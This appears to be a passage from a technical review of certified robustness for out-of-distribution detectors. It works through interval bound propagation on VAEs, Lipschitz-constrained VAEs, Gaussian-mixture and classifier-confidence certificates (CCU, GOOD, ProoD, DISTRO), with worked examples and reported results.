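A certificate rules out every successful perturbation within its budget, which a failed attack cannot do. Researchers have proved two kinds of bound for VAEs. One limits how far an attacker can lower the score of a familiar input, which directly addresses false-alarm attacks. The other limits how far an attacker can move an input's reconstruction, and connecting this limit to a detector takes a further step.

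### Passing intervals through a network

Condessa and Kolter use interval bound propagation. Layer by layer, this method replaces each value the network computes with a range that must contain it for any perturbation within the attacker's budget.

Take an input with two values, 0.6 and 0.4, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The first value can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. They feed two neurons, each with a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero:

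$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

The difference is smallest at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and largest at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4. In the same way, h₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If the network's output is h₁ + h₂, it must lie between 0.8 and 1.6.

For a whole layer with weights W, the method separates the positive weights W₊ from the negative weights W₋. With v̲ and v̄ as the lower and upper ends of the layer's inputs, the ends of its outputs are

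$$\overline{Wv} = W_+\overline{v} + W_-\underline{v}, \qquad \underline{Wv} = W_+\underline{v} + W_-\overline{v}$$

The calculated range always contains the true one but is often too wide. In the example, x₁ − x₂ is never negative, so the ReLUs change nothing and the output is 2x₁. Its true range is 1.0 to 1.4, half as wide as the calculated one. The method overestimates because it bounds each neuron separately. h₁ is lowest when x₂ is 0.5, and h₂ is lowest when x₂ is 0.3, but x₂ can't be both at once. In a deep network, this excess can grow with every layer.

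Running the network only on the lowest and highest inputs, (0.5, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.5), is quicker but doesn't give a valid bound. The first neuron outputs 0.2 in both cases, although its true range is 0 to 0.4. Some of Condessa and Kolter's summary formulas resemble this shortcut, but their text describes the valid procedure, which carries the ranges through every layer.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that the bounds can be quite weak for general networks, but that training a network with a suitable loss makes them tight. Condessa and Kolter apply the same idea to a VAE by training it to maximise the certified score instead of the ordinary one.

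### A lower bound on the ELBO

The calculation starts with an image whose pixel values can each move up or down by up to the budget ε. The encoder turns these ranges into ranges for the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the code.

The code is random because the VAE draws a number η from a standard normal distribution for each code value and computes z = μ + ση, where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose μ lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and σ between 0.5 and 0.8. If η = 1, the code value lies between 0.7 and 1.2. If η = −1, it lies between −0.6 and −0.1, because the lowest value now combines the lowest mean with the highest standard deviation.

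The decoder then turns the range of codes into a range for each reconstructed pixel. The attacker has also changed the input that the VAE compares with the reconstruction, so the worst-case error depends on both ranges. Suppose a pixel is 0.5, the attacker can change it by up to 0.1, and its reconstruction lies between 0.3 and 0.55. The largest possible squared error is 0.09, which occurs when the perturbed pixel is 0.6 and the reconstruction is 0.3.

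The other part of the ELBO penalises codes that stray from the standard normal distribution. Its worst case is also easy to find, because it always occurs at an end of the ranges for μ and σ. Combining the two parts gives a lower bound on the ELBO, apart from a constant:

$$\underline{\mathcal{L}}(x) = \frac12\sum_j\Big(1 + \min_{\sigma_j \in \{\underline\sigma_j,\,\overline\sigma_j\}}(\log\sigma_j^2 - \sigma_j^2) - \max\{\underline\mu_j^2,\overline\mu_j^2\}\Big) - \frac{1}{2\sigma_0^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta\sum_k \max\big\{(x_k+\varepsilon-\underline g_k)^2,\,(x_k-\varepsilon-\overline g_k)^2\big\}$$

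Here g̲ and ḡ are the ends of the reconstruction's range, and σ₀² is the decoder's fixed variance. (The paper's printed formula adds the reconstruction term, but the definition of the ELBO requires subtracting its largest value.)

If this bound is at or above the detector's threshold, no perturbation within the budget can make the detector reject the image. This includes perturbations that only mislead the encoder.

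The formula averages over all draws of η, so a bound computed from a few draws is an estimate. A detector could avoid this uncertainty by using the same draws for every image, since the bound holds for each draw separately.

### How much the certificate costs

Condessa and Kolter trained VAEs on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with several perturbation budgets. The table gives average scores on test images, and each certified score is for the budget used in training. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels.

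| Training budget | MNIST, clean | MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary VAE) | −28.36 | – | −76.13 | – |
| 0.01 | −32.35 | −36.06 | −92.74 | −111.55 |
| 0.02 | −33.97 | −39.21 | −97.39 | −132.14 |
| 0.05 | −36.78 | −44.39 | −105.17 | −193.91 |
| 0.1 | −43.41 | −54.49 | −138.55 | −296.52 |

With a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, the clean score is 15 nats worse than the ordinary VAE's, and an attacker can lower it by at most another 11 nats on average. On CIFAR-10, the clean score is 62 nats worse, and an attacker may be able to lower it by up to another 158 nats. That bound may be loose, in which case no attack could lower the score by that much.

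The MNIST bound seems fairly tight. Condessa and Kolter attacked ten test digits by projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.1. The ordinary VAE's average score fell from −28.28 to −113.97, while the average for the VAE trained with the same budget fell only from −41.31 to −50.06, a drop of 8.8 nats. The certificate allows an average drop of 11 nats over the whole test set.

A VAE trained with a budget of 0.01 also did much better than the ordinary one, falling from −31.10 to −59.08. The attack's budget was ten times the training budget, so the certificate does not cover this result. The evidence for robustness at that budget is only empirical, as with the adversarially trained flows discussed earlier.

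The certified models also generated worse images. Samples from the more robust models were less sharp on MNIST and were blurs on CIFAR-10. A VAE that reproduces only the blurred content of an image makes the smallest errors on images that were already smooth, so robust training might strengthen the existing bias towards simple images in OOD detection. Condessa and Kolter didn't test this.

### Setting a threshold that respects the certificate

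An engineer can limit false alarms under attack by setting the threshold at the 5th percentile of the certified scores of held-out normal images. A new normal image then has about a 95% chance of a certified score above the threshold, and if it does, no perturbation within the budget can get it rejected. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 5%, even if someone attacks every image. This is an inference from Condessa and Kolter's certificate, since they set no thresholds.

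But a detector with a lower threshold accepts more OOD inputs. Suppose the clean scores of CIFAR-10 images average −139 with a standard deviation of 30, and the scores of some OOD images average −250 with the same standard deviation. If both are normally distributed, a threshold that rejects 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images is about −188 and catches 98% of the OOD images. If the certified score of every CIFAR-10 image is 158 nats below its clean score, the new threshold is −346, and the detector catches fewer than one OOD image in a thousand. With a gap of 11 nats, as on MNIST, it would still catch about 96%.

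The averages in this example come from the table or are made up for illustration, and the real loss depends on the scores of OOD images. Condessa and Kolter did not test OOD detection. They left into-distribution attacks to future work, partly because it is hard to represent every kind of image outside the training distribution.

A detector can have a strong certificate and still be useless. If a model gave every image the same score, no attacker could lower the score of a normal image, but the model couldn't detect anything. A proof that a perturbed OOD image will be rejected has to put an upper bound on that image's score.

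### Attacks on reconstructions

Other work on VAEs concerns the reconstruction instead of the score. In a latent space attack, the attacker chooses an input and a target image, then looks for a small perturbation that gives the input nearly the same distribution over codes as the target. The decoder then reconstructs something like the target. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2022) shows VAEs reconstructing a perturbed handwritten 7 as something resembling a 2.

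A maximum damage attack has no target. The attacker simply moves the reconstruction as far as possible from the original one:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le c}\;\|g(z_\delta) - g(z)\|_2$$

where g is the decoder, z is a code drawn for the original input, z_δ is a code drawn for the perturbed input and c is the budget.

For a detector based on reconstruction error, these attacks would usually cause false alarms. If the VAE reconstructs a slightly altered 7 as a 2, the reconstruction no longer matches the input, so the error rises. To get an OOD image accepted, an attacker needs the reconstruction to resemble the perturbed image. Perturbing a picture of a spiral so that the encoder gives it the code of a 7 wouldn't achieve this, because the decoder would produce a 7, but it could fool a detector that uses only the code.

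Almost any perturbation changes a reconstruction at least slightly, and because a VAE samples its codes at random, its reconstructions vary even when the input stays the same. A definition of robustness therefore has to allow some change. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) call a model r-robust to a perturbation if the reconstruction is more likely than not to move by at most r. An input's margin is the perturbation size below which the model is always r-robust.

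They estimate the margin of a trained VAE as

$$\frac{\min_i \sigma_i(x)\;\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J(x)\|_F}$$

Here p is the probability that random coding alone moves the reconstruction by at most r, and Φ⁻¹ converts p to a number of standard deviations. The norm ‖J(x)‖_F measures how much the mean code changes when the input changes slightly. For example, if the smallest standard deviation is 0.1, p is 0.975 and ‖J(x)‖_F is 2, the margin is about 0.1.

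The formula isn't a certificate because it drops terms that vanish only for very small perturbations. It also assumes that the attacker affects only the mean of the code. To support that assumption, Camuto and colleagues attacked 25 images for each of several VAEs trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that most of the damage came from changes in the mean rather than the standard deviation.

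### Limiting how much a network can stretch

Barrett and colleagues obtain a true certificate by limiting how strongly the encoder and decoder can react to their inputs. A function f is M-Lipschitz if

$$\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|_2 \le M\,\|x_1 - x_2\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs. The smallest such M is the function's Lipschitz constant. If M is 5, moving the input by 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.5.

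*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound, but it can be very loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the network's actual constant is 1.

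Barrett and colleagues avoid much of this looseness by building the limit into the network. They adjust each weight matrix to be orthonormal, so it doesn't stretch any direction, and multiply its output by a chosen factor. To give a three-layer network an overall limit of 5, they use a factor of 5^(1/3), or about 1.71, in each layer. They also replace most ReLUs with GroupSort, which sorts small groups of values. ReLU can erase differences between inputs by setting negative values to zero, whereas sorting keeps all the values and lets a constrained network represent more functions.

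This method suits some architectures better than others. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* excludes networks with attention layers because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Only very recent work has begun to address this. Barrett and colleagues tested small, fully connected VAEs with ten-dimensional codes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

### The guaranteed margin

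Barrett and colleagues call a model (r, ε)-robust to a perturbation δ if the reconstruction moves by at most r with probability greater than ε. The rest of this section follows their notation, in which ε is a probability, not a perturbation budget. Setting ε to 0.5 gives Camuto and colleagues' definition.

Let a be the Lipschitz constant of the decoder and b that of the encoder's mean, and fix the standard deviations of the code at σ. A perturbation δ moves the mean of the code by at most b‖δ‖. Two separate random draws add 2‖σ‖² to the average squared distance between the codes, which Barrett and colleagues round up to 4‖σ‖². The reconstruction can move by more than r only if the codes are more than r/a apart. Markov's inequality limits the probability of a large value by its average, so

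$$\Pr\big(\|g(z_\delta)-g(z)\|_2 > r\big) \le \frac{b^2\|\delta\|_2^2 + 4\|\sigma\|_2^2}{(r/a)^2}$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most 1 − ε and solving for ‖δ‖ gives a margin that holds for every input:

$$\frac{\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)(r/a)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|_2^2}}{b}$$

With r = 5, ε = 0.5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the margin is √(0.5 − 0.04)/5, or 0.14, if both Lipschitz constants are 5, and √(12.5 − 0.04), or 3.53, if both are 1. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, perturbations of these sizes change each pixel by about 1 and 32 grey levels, respectively. Allowing the reconstruction to move by 5 is generous, since that is enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white.

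Barrett and colleagues also derive a bound from the chi-square distribution, which describes the squared length of Gaussian noise. The guaranteed margin is the larger of the two bounds. The table gives both for a ten-dimensional code, with r = 5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1 as before.

| Probability ε | Bound | Both constants 5 | Both constants 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Markov | 0.14 | 3.53 |
| 0.5 | chi-square | 0.06 | 4.32 |
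| 0.99 | Markov | none | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | chi-square | 0.007 | 4.03 |

When both constants are 1, the guaranteed margin at ε = 0.5 is 4.32, better than the 3.53 from Markov's inequality. When both are 5, requiring 99% instead of 50% reduces the margin from 0.14 to 0.007.

The lower probability offers little protection from an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. If each attempt has a 50% chance of moving the reconstruction by more than r, ten independent attempts have a 99.9% chance of doing so at least once. An operator can remove this risk by decoding the mean of the code instead of a random sample. The reconstruction then always moves by at most ab‖δ‖, so the margin is r/(ab), which is 0.2 when a = b = 5 and 5 when a = b = 1.

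### Why small constants are hard to use

Constants of 1 give attractive margins, but Barrett and colleagues found that the useful constants in their experiments were between about 5 and 10. Smaller constants damaged the VAE's general performance too much, while larger ones left it behaving much like an ordinary VAE.

Suppose the VAE has to reconstruct two images that are 10 apart. If the decoder's Lipschitz constant is 1, their codes must also be at least 10 apart, but two random draws from a ten-dimensional standard normal distribution are typically only about 4.5 apart. If the constant is 5, the codes need to be only 2 apart.

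Barrett and colleagues found that the constrained VAEs spread their codes much more widely than ordinary VAEs, so the codes of real images overlapped little with the standard normal distribution from which a VAE generates new images. Giving more weight to the ELBO's penalty for this mismatch reduced the spread.

This spread is itself a problem for a likelihood-based detector, because the model would assign low probability to the codes of normal images, and the decoder would generate images from codes unlike those it was trained on. Stable reconstructions therefore don't imply a good density model.

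### Measured margins

Barrett and colleagues estimated the real margin by starting with a large perturbation budget and running several maximum damage attacks from random starting points. They reduced the budget until none of the attacks could move the reconstruction by more than r at least half the time. They did this for 25 MNIST images with r = 8.

The constrained VAEs had larger average margins than an ordinary VAE at every Lipschitz constant tested, and the margins grew steadily as the constants fell. Reconstruction quality also fell, so there is a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. The true margin lies between the certified margin, which can't exceed it, and the measured margin, which may be too large because an attack can miss the best perturbation. *LiST* (2026) describes a classifier's true accuracy under attack as lying between its certified and measured accuracy in the same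 way.

The interval can be wide. On both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the measured margins exceeded the guaranteed ones for every image, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees can understate the VAE's robustness. If both constants are at least 5 and r is 8, the guaranteed margin is at most 8/25, or 0.32. Yet in one of their demonstrations, a constrained VAE's reconstructions withstood attacks of length 3, or about 27 grey levels per pixel.

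The effect of the code's noise is less clear. In the guarantee, a larger σ always reduces the margin, because the noise also moves the reconstruction. Camuto and colleagues found that VAEs with more noise tended to have larger margins, perhaps because the noise makes a small shift in the mean less important. When Barrett and colleagues varied σ directly, it had little effect compared with the Lipschitz constants.

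Certificates designed for one input at a time can be tighter than global ones. *Center Smoothing* (2021) runs a network on many noisy copies of an input and chooses an output close to most of the others. In tests on autoencoders, it bounded how far the output could move more tightly than a global bound for smoothed networks did, at every perturbation size tried. The method can use the network's behaviour around a particular input, whereas a Lipschitz constant has to hold for every input. However, the detector has to run the network many times for each image.

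*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews a decade of work on Lipschitz-constrained networks and describes uses beyond certification, such as ensuring that simulations of audio circuits converge. Some recent work on larger VAEs instead uses adversarial training, which gives no certificate. For example, *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) fine-tunes the VAE of the image generator Stable Diffusion on 100,000 images, using perturbations of up to 8 grey levels.

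### From stable reconstructions to a detector

Barrett and colleagues' guarantee keeps the reconstruction of a perturbed input close to the reconstruction of the original input, but either reconstruction can still be far from its input. For example, a VAE that produced the same grey square for every image would satisfy the definition for any r and any perturbation.

The guarantee applies to every input, including unfamiliar ones. If a VAE trained on digits reconstructs a shoe as a blurry 8, it will reconstruct a slightly perturbed shoe as nearly the same 8. If it reconstructs the shoe accurately, it will reconstruct the perturbed shoe almost as accurately, and a detector based on reconstruction error may accept both.

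The guarantee does limit how much an attacker can lower the reconstruction error. Barrett and colleagues don't derive this limit, but it follows from their theorem and the triangle inequality. Let x̂ be the reconstruction of x, and let x̂_δ be the reconstruction of x + δ. Going from x to x̂ by way of x + δ and x̂_δ can't be shorter than going directly, so

$$\|x - \hat x\| \le \|\delta\| + \|(x+\delta) - \hat x_\delta\| + \|\hat x_\delta - \hat x\|$$

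The last term is at most r with probability greater than ε, provided that δ is within the margin. Rearranging gives

$$\|(x+\delta) - \hat x_\delta\| \ge \|x-\hat x\| - \|\delta\| - r$$

A perturbation within the margin therefore lowers the error by at most ‖δ‖ + r, with the stated probability. By the same argument, it raises the error of a familiar input by at most that amount.

Suppose both constants are 5, r is 5 and the perturbation has length 0.13, just within the margin of 0.14. The error can fall by at most 5.13. If the detector rejects errors above 6, an OOD image with an error of 12 keeps an error of at least 6.87, so the detector still rejects it with probability above one half. If the image's error were 11, it might fall to 5.87 and the image would pass.

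Decoding the mean of the code gives a better bound. The reconstruction then moves by at most ab‖δ‖, so the error changes by at most (1 + ab)‖δ‖, or 3.38 in this example. The detector is certain to reject any perturbed image whose original error was above 9.38. Guaranteeing no false alarms as well requires familiar images to have original errors of at most 2.62. Together, the two guarantees require a gap of nearly 6.8 between the errors of familiar and unfamiliar images.

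The required gap quickly becomes impractically large. Changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 8 grey levels, a common budget in attack experiments, gives a perturbation of length 0.88. With constants of 5, the guarantee only limits the change in error to 22.8, while the largest possible distance between two images of this size is 28. With constants of 1, the change would be at most 1.76, but the VAE might no longer reconstruct familiar digits with low error.

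Similar reasoning gives a bound for a detector that uses the ELBO. Suppose the decoder is Gaussian with variance σ₀² and the noise in the code is fixed. Let ē be the average reconstruction error over random codes, and let k = (1 + ab)‖δ‖. Comparing the original and perturbed inputs with the same random draws shows that the ELBO falls by at most

$$\frac{2k\bar e + k^2}{2\sigma_0^2} + b\,\|\delta\|\,\|\mu(x)\| + \frac{b^2\|\delta\|^2}{2}$$

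The bound is 18 nats with constants of 5, σ₀ = 1, an average error of 5, a mean code of length 3 and a perturbation of length 0.1. It falls to 1.3 nats if the constants are 1. This bound is also an inference. It doesn't apply unchanged to Barrett and colleagues' own VAEs, which use a different decoder distribution. Lipschitz constants can also limit how far the ELBO rises, which is what matters for a perturbed OOD input.

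## Can it be proved that a perturbed unfamiliar input will be rejected?

A detector is certain to reject a perturbed OOD input only if the highest score the attacker can reach is still below the threshold:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} s(x+\delta) < \tau$$

A proof therefore needs an upper bound on the score that holds for every perturbation within the budget. The VAE certificate in the previous section can't provide one because it is a lower bound on the ELBO. If an image of a shoe is guaranteed to score at least −300, an attacker might still be able to raise its score to −50.

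### Turning the ELBO bound around

Condessa and Kolter leave into-distribution attacks to future work, but they give formulas for the bounds on each term needed for an upper bound on the ELBO. These formulas can't be reused as they are, because they take the smallest possible square of a value to be the smaller of the squares at the two ends of its range. For a value between −1 and 2, that gives 1, but the value could be 0, and its square would then be 0. The lower bound on the ELBO doesn't have this problem because it uses the largest square, which always occurs at an end of the range.

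The mistake makes the attacker look weaker than they are. Suppose the mean of a code value lies between −1 and 2 and its standard deviation between 0.5 and 1.5. The printed formula then gives an ELBO penalty of at least 0.72 nats for this code value. But the penalty is actually zero when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, which are both within range. Condessa and Kolter's codes have 50 values, so the total error could reach 36 nats, and a detector could wrongly certify that it will reject an image that an attacker can get accepted.

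The reconstruction term has the same flaw. In the earlier example, a perturbed pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its reconstruction between 0.3 and 0.55. The ranges overlap, so the error could be zero, but the printed formula gives at least 0.0225. A valid upper bound, apart from a constant, is

$$\overline{\mathcal{L}}(x) = \frac12\sum_j\Big(1 + \max_{\underline\sigma_j \le \sigma_j \le \overline\sigma_j}(\log\sigma_j^2 - \sigma_j^2) - \min_{\underline\mu_j \le \mu_j \le \overline\mu_j}\mu_j^2\Big) - \frac{1}{2\sigma_0^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta\sum_k \mathrm{gap}_k^2$$

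where gap_k is the distance between the range of pixel k and the range of its reconstruction, or zero if they overlap.

This bound is correct but may be useless. If the ranges are so wide that they all overlap, the reconstruction term drops out and almost any image could pass. Keeping the ranges narrow around OOD images would probably require training on such images. The bound also applies only to detectors that score inputs by the ELBO. The true log-likelihood can be higher than the ELBO, so a detector that estimates it more closely would need a separate proof.

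### Margins and Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant gives a simpler proof. Suppose the score changes by at most L per unit of perturbation, and an OOD input scores m below the threshold. Then

$$s(x+\delta) \le s(x) + L\|\delta\| = \tau - m + L\|\delta\|$$

so the detector rejects the input under every perturbation shorter than m/L. Multiplying the score by a constant doesn't help, because m and L grow by the same factor.

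In the earlier Gaussian example, the distance from the origin changes by at most 1 per unit of movement, and the outlier is 2.93 beyond the threshold. Its certified radius is therefore 2.93, which is also the length of the shortest successful attack. The log-likelihood ranks inputs in the same order, but because its slope grows with distance, the same argument gives a radius of only about 2.7.

For an ordinary Glow, the certificate is nearly useless. When Pope and colleagues perturbed each pixel value by up to 1 grey level, the total score changed by about 8,900 bits on average, so L is at least 8,900 bits per grey level. An OOD image that scores 1,000 bits below the threshold then has a certified radius of at most 0.11 grey levels, which is less than the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image.

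L also has to cover larger perturbations. At 4 grey levels, the average score moved by about 970,000 bits, so L must be above 240,000. Even a noise image 30,000 bits below the threshold would then get a radius of only about 0.12 levels. A finite L may not exist, because Glow's rescaling layers have no global limit on how much they stretch space.

An attack may still fail when the certificate is empty. Pope and colleagues got their figures by lowering the scores of familiar images, and the score might rise much more slowly around a particular OOD image.

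A VAE with built-in Lipschitz limits is a better candidate. Let a and b be the constants of the decoder and the encoder's mean, ē the average reconstruction error and μ(x) the mean code. By the same reasoning as for the fall in the previous section, the ELBO can rise by at most

$$\frac{(1+ab)\,\|\delta\|\,\bar e}{\sigma_0^2} + b\,\|\delta\|\,\|\mu(x)\|$$

With constants of 5, σ₀ = 1, an error of 12, a mean code of length 3 and a perturbation of length 0.1 (about 1 grey level per pixel on an MNIST image), the bound is about 33 nats. If an OOD image scores further than this below the threshold, the detector would certainly still reject it after the perturbation. This bound is an inference, and it assumes a VAE with a Gaussian decoder and fixed noise in the code.

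### Gaussian mixtures on pixels

A Gaussian mixture builds a density by adding several Gaussians with different centres. It is easy to bound because each Gaussian depends only on the distance to its own centre, and a move of length r shortens that distance by at most r. For K Gaussians with weights w_k, centres μ_k and standard deviations σ_k, this gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} p(x+\delta) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w_k}{(2\pi\sigma_k^2)^{D/2}} \exp\left(-\frac{\max(\|x-\mu_k\|_2 - r,\,0)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right)$$

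The bound is exact for a single Gaussian but usually too high for several, because an attacker can't move the input straight towards every centre at once. If the bound is below the threshold of a detector that uses this likelihood, the detector will provably reject the perturbed input.

Meinke and Hein's Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU) combines a classifier with two such densities, one for normal data and one for outliers. Where the outlier density dominates, CCU moves the classifier's output towards equal probabilities for all classes. An upper bound on the normal density and a lower bound on the outlier density therefore limit the classifier's confidence, which is the probability of its most likely class. CCU uses explicit likelihoods, but its final score is this confidence.

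CCU's guarantee uses an ℓ2-type distance scaled to the data. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain that the guarantee covers balls around uniform noise and points far from the training data, but is not meaningful around images that resemble the training data. They also tested CCU on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, or 2.55 grey levels, and its certified AUROC was 0 on every OOD dataset they report, including noise. On clean data, CCU's accuracy was 91.6%, against 90.1% for an ordinary network, and its AUROC for SVHN was 0.971.

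Liang and colleagues say their attack on CCU failed because CCU's Gaussian mixtures work directly on pixels and so lose no dimensions. But nearly all their other CIFAR-10 attacks started from random noise, which CCU handles best. If their attack on CCU did too, it was an easy test. When Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked CCU, its AUROC stayed at 1.000 for noise but fell to 0.148 for SVHN and 0.233 for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs from 100 other classes. Liang and colleagues also warn that Gaussian mixtures are hard to fit to high-dimensional data such as medical images.

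### Interval bounds on a classifier's confidence

Bitterwolf and colleagues' own method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), applies interval bound propagation to a classifier and rejects inputs with low confidence. It does not use likelihood.

Confidence depends only on the differences between the classifier's outputs f₁, …, f_K. If u_kl is an upper bound on f_k − f_l over the whole budget, then

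$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{Conf}(x+\delta) \le \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l} e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

with u_kk = 0. Suppose there are ten classes. If no difference can exceed 0.5, the confidence is at most 15.5%, not far above the minimum of 10%. If differences can reach 5, the limit is 94%, and the certificate is of little use.

Training penalises large bounds on a separate set of 50 million images from the web. Some show the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-10, and forcing low confidence on those also lowers confidence on familiar images. A variant called GOOD₈₀ therefore applies the worst-case penalty only to the 80% of these images with the lowest bounds in each batch, while GOOD₁₀₀ applies it to all of them. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, GOOD₈₀ guarantees that confidence stays below 22.7% under any change of up to 2.55 grey levels.

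The certified AUROC compares the detector's confidence on an unperturbed familiar image with an upper bound on its confidence on a perturbed OOD image. It therefore covers attacks that make OOD images look familiar, but not attacks that cause familiar images to be rejected.

| Trained on | Budget, grey levels | Version | Tested against | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
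| SVHN | 7.65 | GOOD₁₀₀ | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| MNIST | 76.5 | GOOD₁₀₀ | Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.780 |
| MNIST | 76.5 | GOOD₁₀₀ | handwritten letters | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.55 | GOOD₈₀ | CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.55 | GOOD₁₀₀ | CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

The results are strong on SVHN, where the AUROC under attack is close to the guaranteed AUROC and the network classifies 96.3% of house numbers correctly, against 95.5% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, GOOD₈₀ and GOOD₁₀₀ both match the ordinary network's accuracy of 90.1%, but their guarantees are weak. Against CIFAR-100, GOOD₈₀'s guaranteed AUROC is below chance. GOOD₁₀₀'s is slightly higher, but its clean AUROC is only 0.700, against 0.843 for the ordinary network.

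The result for letters is harder to interpret. A change of 76 grey levels can add or remove much of a pen stroke, so some of the perturbed letters may look like digits.

A certified AUROC of 0 can also be misleading. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested ACET, a classifier trained on adversarially perturbed outliers. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, its AUROC under attack was 0.880, but its certified AUROC was 0. ACET's training does nothing to keep interval bounds tight, so the zero is probably due to loose bounds rather than a weak detector.

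### A separate certified discriminator

GOOD asks one network to classify well and to have tight bounds. ProoD, a later method by Meinke and colleagues, splits the work between two. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, describe its output as

$$P(y|x) = P(y|x,\mathrm{in})\,P(\mathrm{in}|x) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - P(\mathrm{in}|x)\big)$$

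An ordinary classifier provides P(y|x, in), and a small discriminator estimates P(in|x), the probability that x is familiar. Since the classifier's probabilities can't exceed 1, the combined confidence for K classes is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K)P(in|x), so only the discriminator needs interval bounds. With ten classes, if P(in|x) can't exceed 0.3 anywhere within the allowed perturbation, the confidence can't exceed 0.37, however badly an attacker fools the classifier.

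By Bayes' rule, a perfect discriminator's output would depend on the ratio of the density of normal data to the density of the training outliers. ProoD therefore learns something like a likelihood ratio without calculating a likelihood.

Franco and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with the same ℓ∞ budget of 2.55 grey levels, averaging over several OOD datasets that include artificial noise. ProoD had an accuracy of 95.5% and a clean AUROC of 0.987, almost identical to those of an uncertified classifier trained on outliers. Its certified AUROC was 0.596. GOOD had an accuracy of 90.1%, a clean AUROC of 0.931 and a certified AUROC of 0.575.

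These averages don't show how much the methods differ at the threshold a detector would use. When the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images, GOOD can prove that about 28% of the OOD images will be rejected, but ProoD can't prove this for any of them. After Franco and colleagues retrained ProoD with 50,000 outlier images, it could prove rejection for 8%.

### Randomized smoothing with a denoiser

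Franco and colleagues' own method, DISTRO, adds a diffusion model in front of ProoD's classifier. The diffusion model only removes noise from the input, in a single step, and the score is still a classifier's confidence rather than a likelihood.

The certificate they add comes from randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over many copies of the input with Gaussian noise. Whatever the network, the average changes by at most √(2/π)/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the smoothed confidence p is above 0.5, their theorem gives

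$$\mathrm{Conf}(x+\delta) \le p + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\Phi^{-1}(p) \quad\text{for all}\quad \|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.12 and p = 0.6, the confidence stays below 0.80 within a radius of 0.03. But once p is above about 0.66, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, because confidence can't be higher than 1.

Franco and colleagues report a guaranteed ℓ2 AUROC of 0.890 for DISTRO on CIFAR-10, against 0.524 for ProoD. But the 0.890 measures how well the smoothed confidence p separates unperturbed images, and doesn't show that OOD images would still score lower after an attack. The researchers apply the bound to both familiar and OOD images, let the radius vary with p, and give a score of 0 to every image with p at or below 0.5. Because the bound rises with p, ranking images by the bound is the same as ranking them by p, except that all images scored 0 are tied. An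 OOD image with a score of 0 counts as safe even if an attacker could raise its confidence.

Smoothing can still give a certificate, because the limit on the slope holds for every p. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and an OOD image has a smoothed confidence of 0.3. With σ = 0.12, the slope is at most 6.65, so no perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.09 can raise the confidence to the threshold. A sharper standard smoothing bound, σ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.3)), raises the 0.09 to 0.22, equivalent to changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by about 1 grey level.

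DISTRO keeps ProoD's clean accuracy and AUROC. Its main drawback is the computation it requires. Each ℓ2 certificate uses 10,000 noisy copies of the image and still has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. DISTRO's ℓ∞ certificate comes from ProoD's discriminator, so its certified AUROC of 0.595 is no better than ProoD's.

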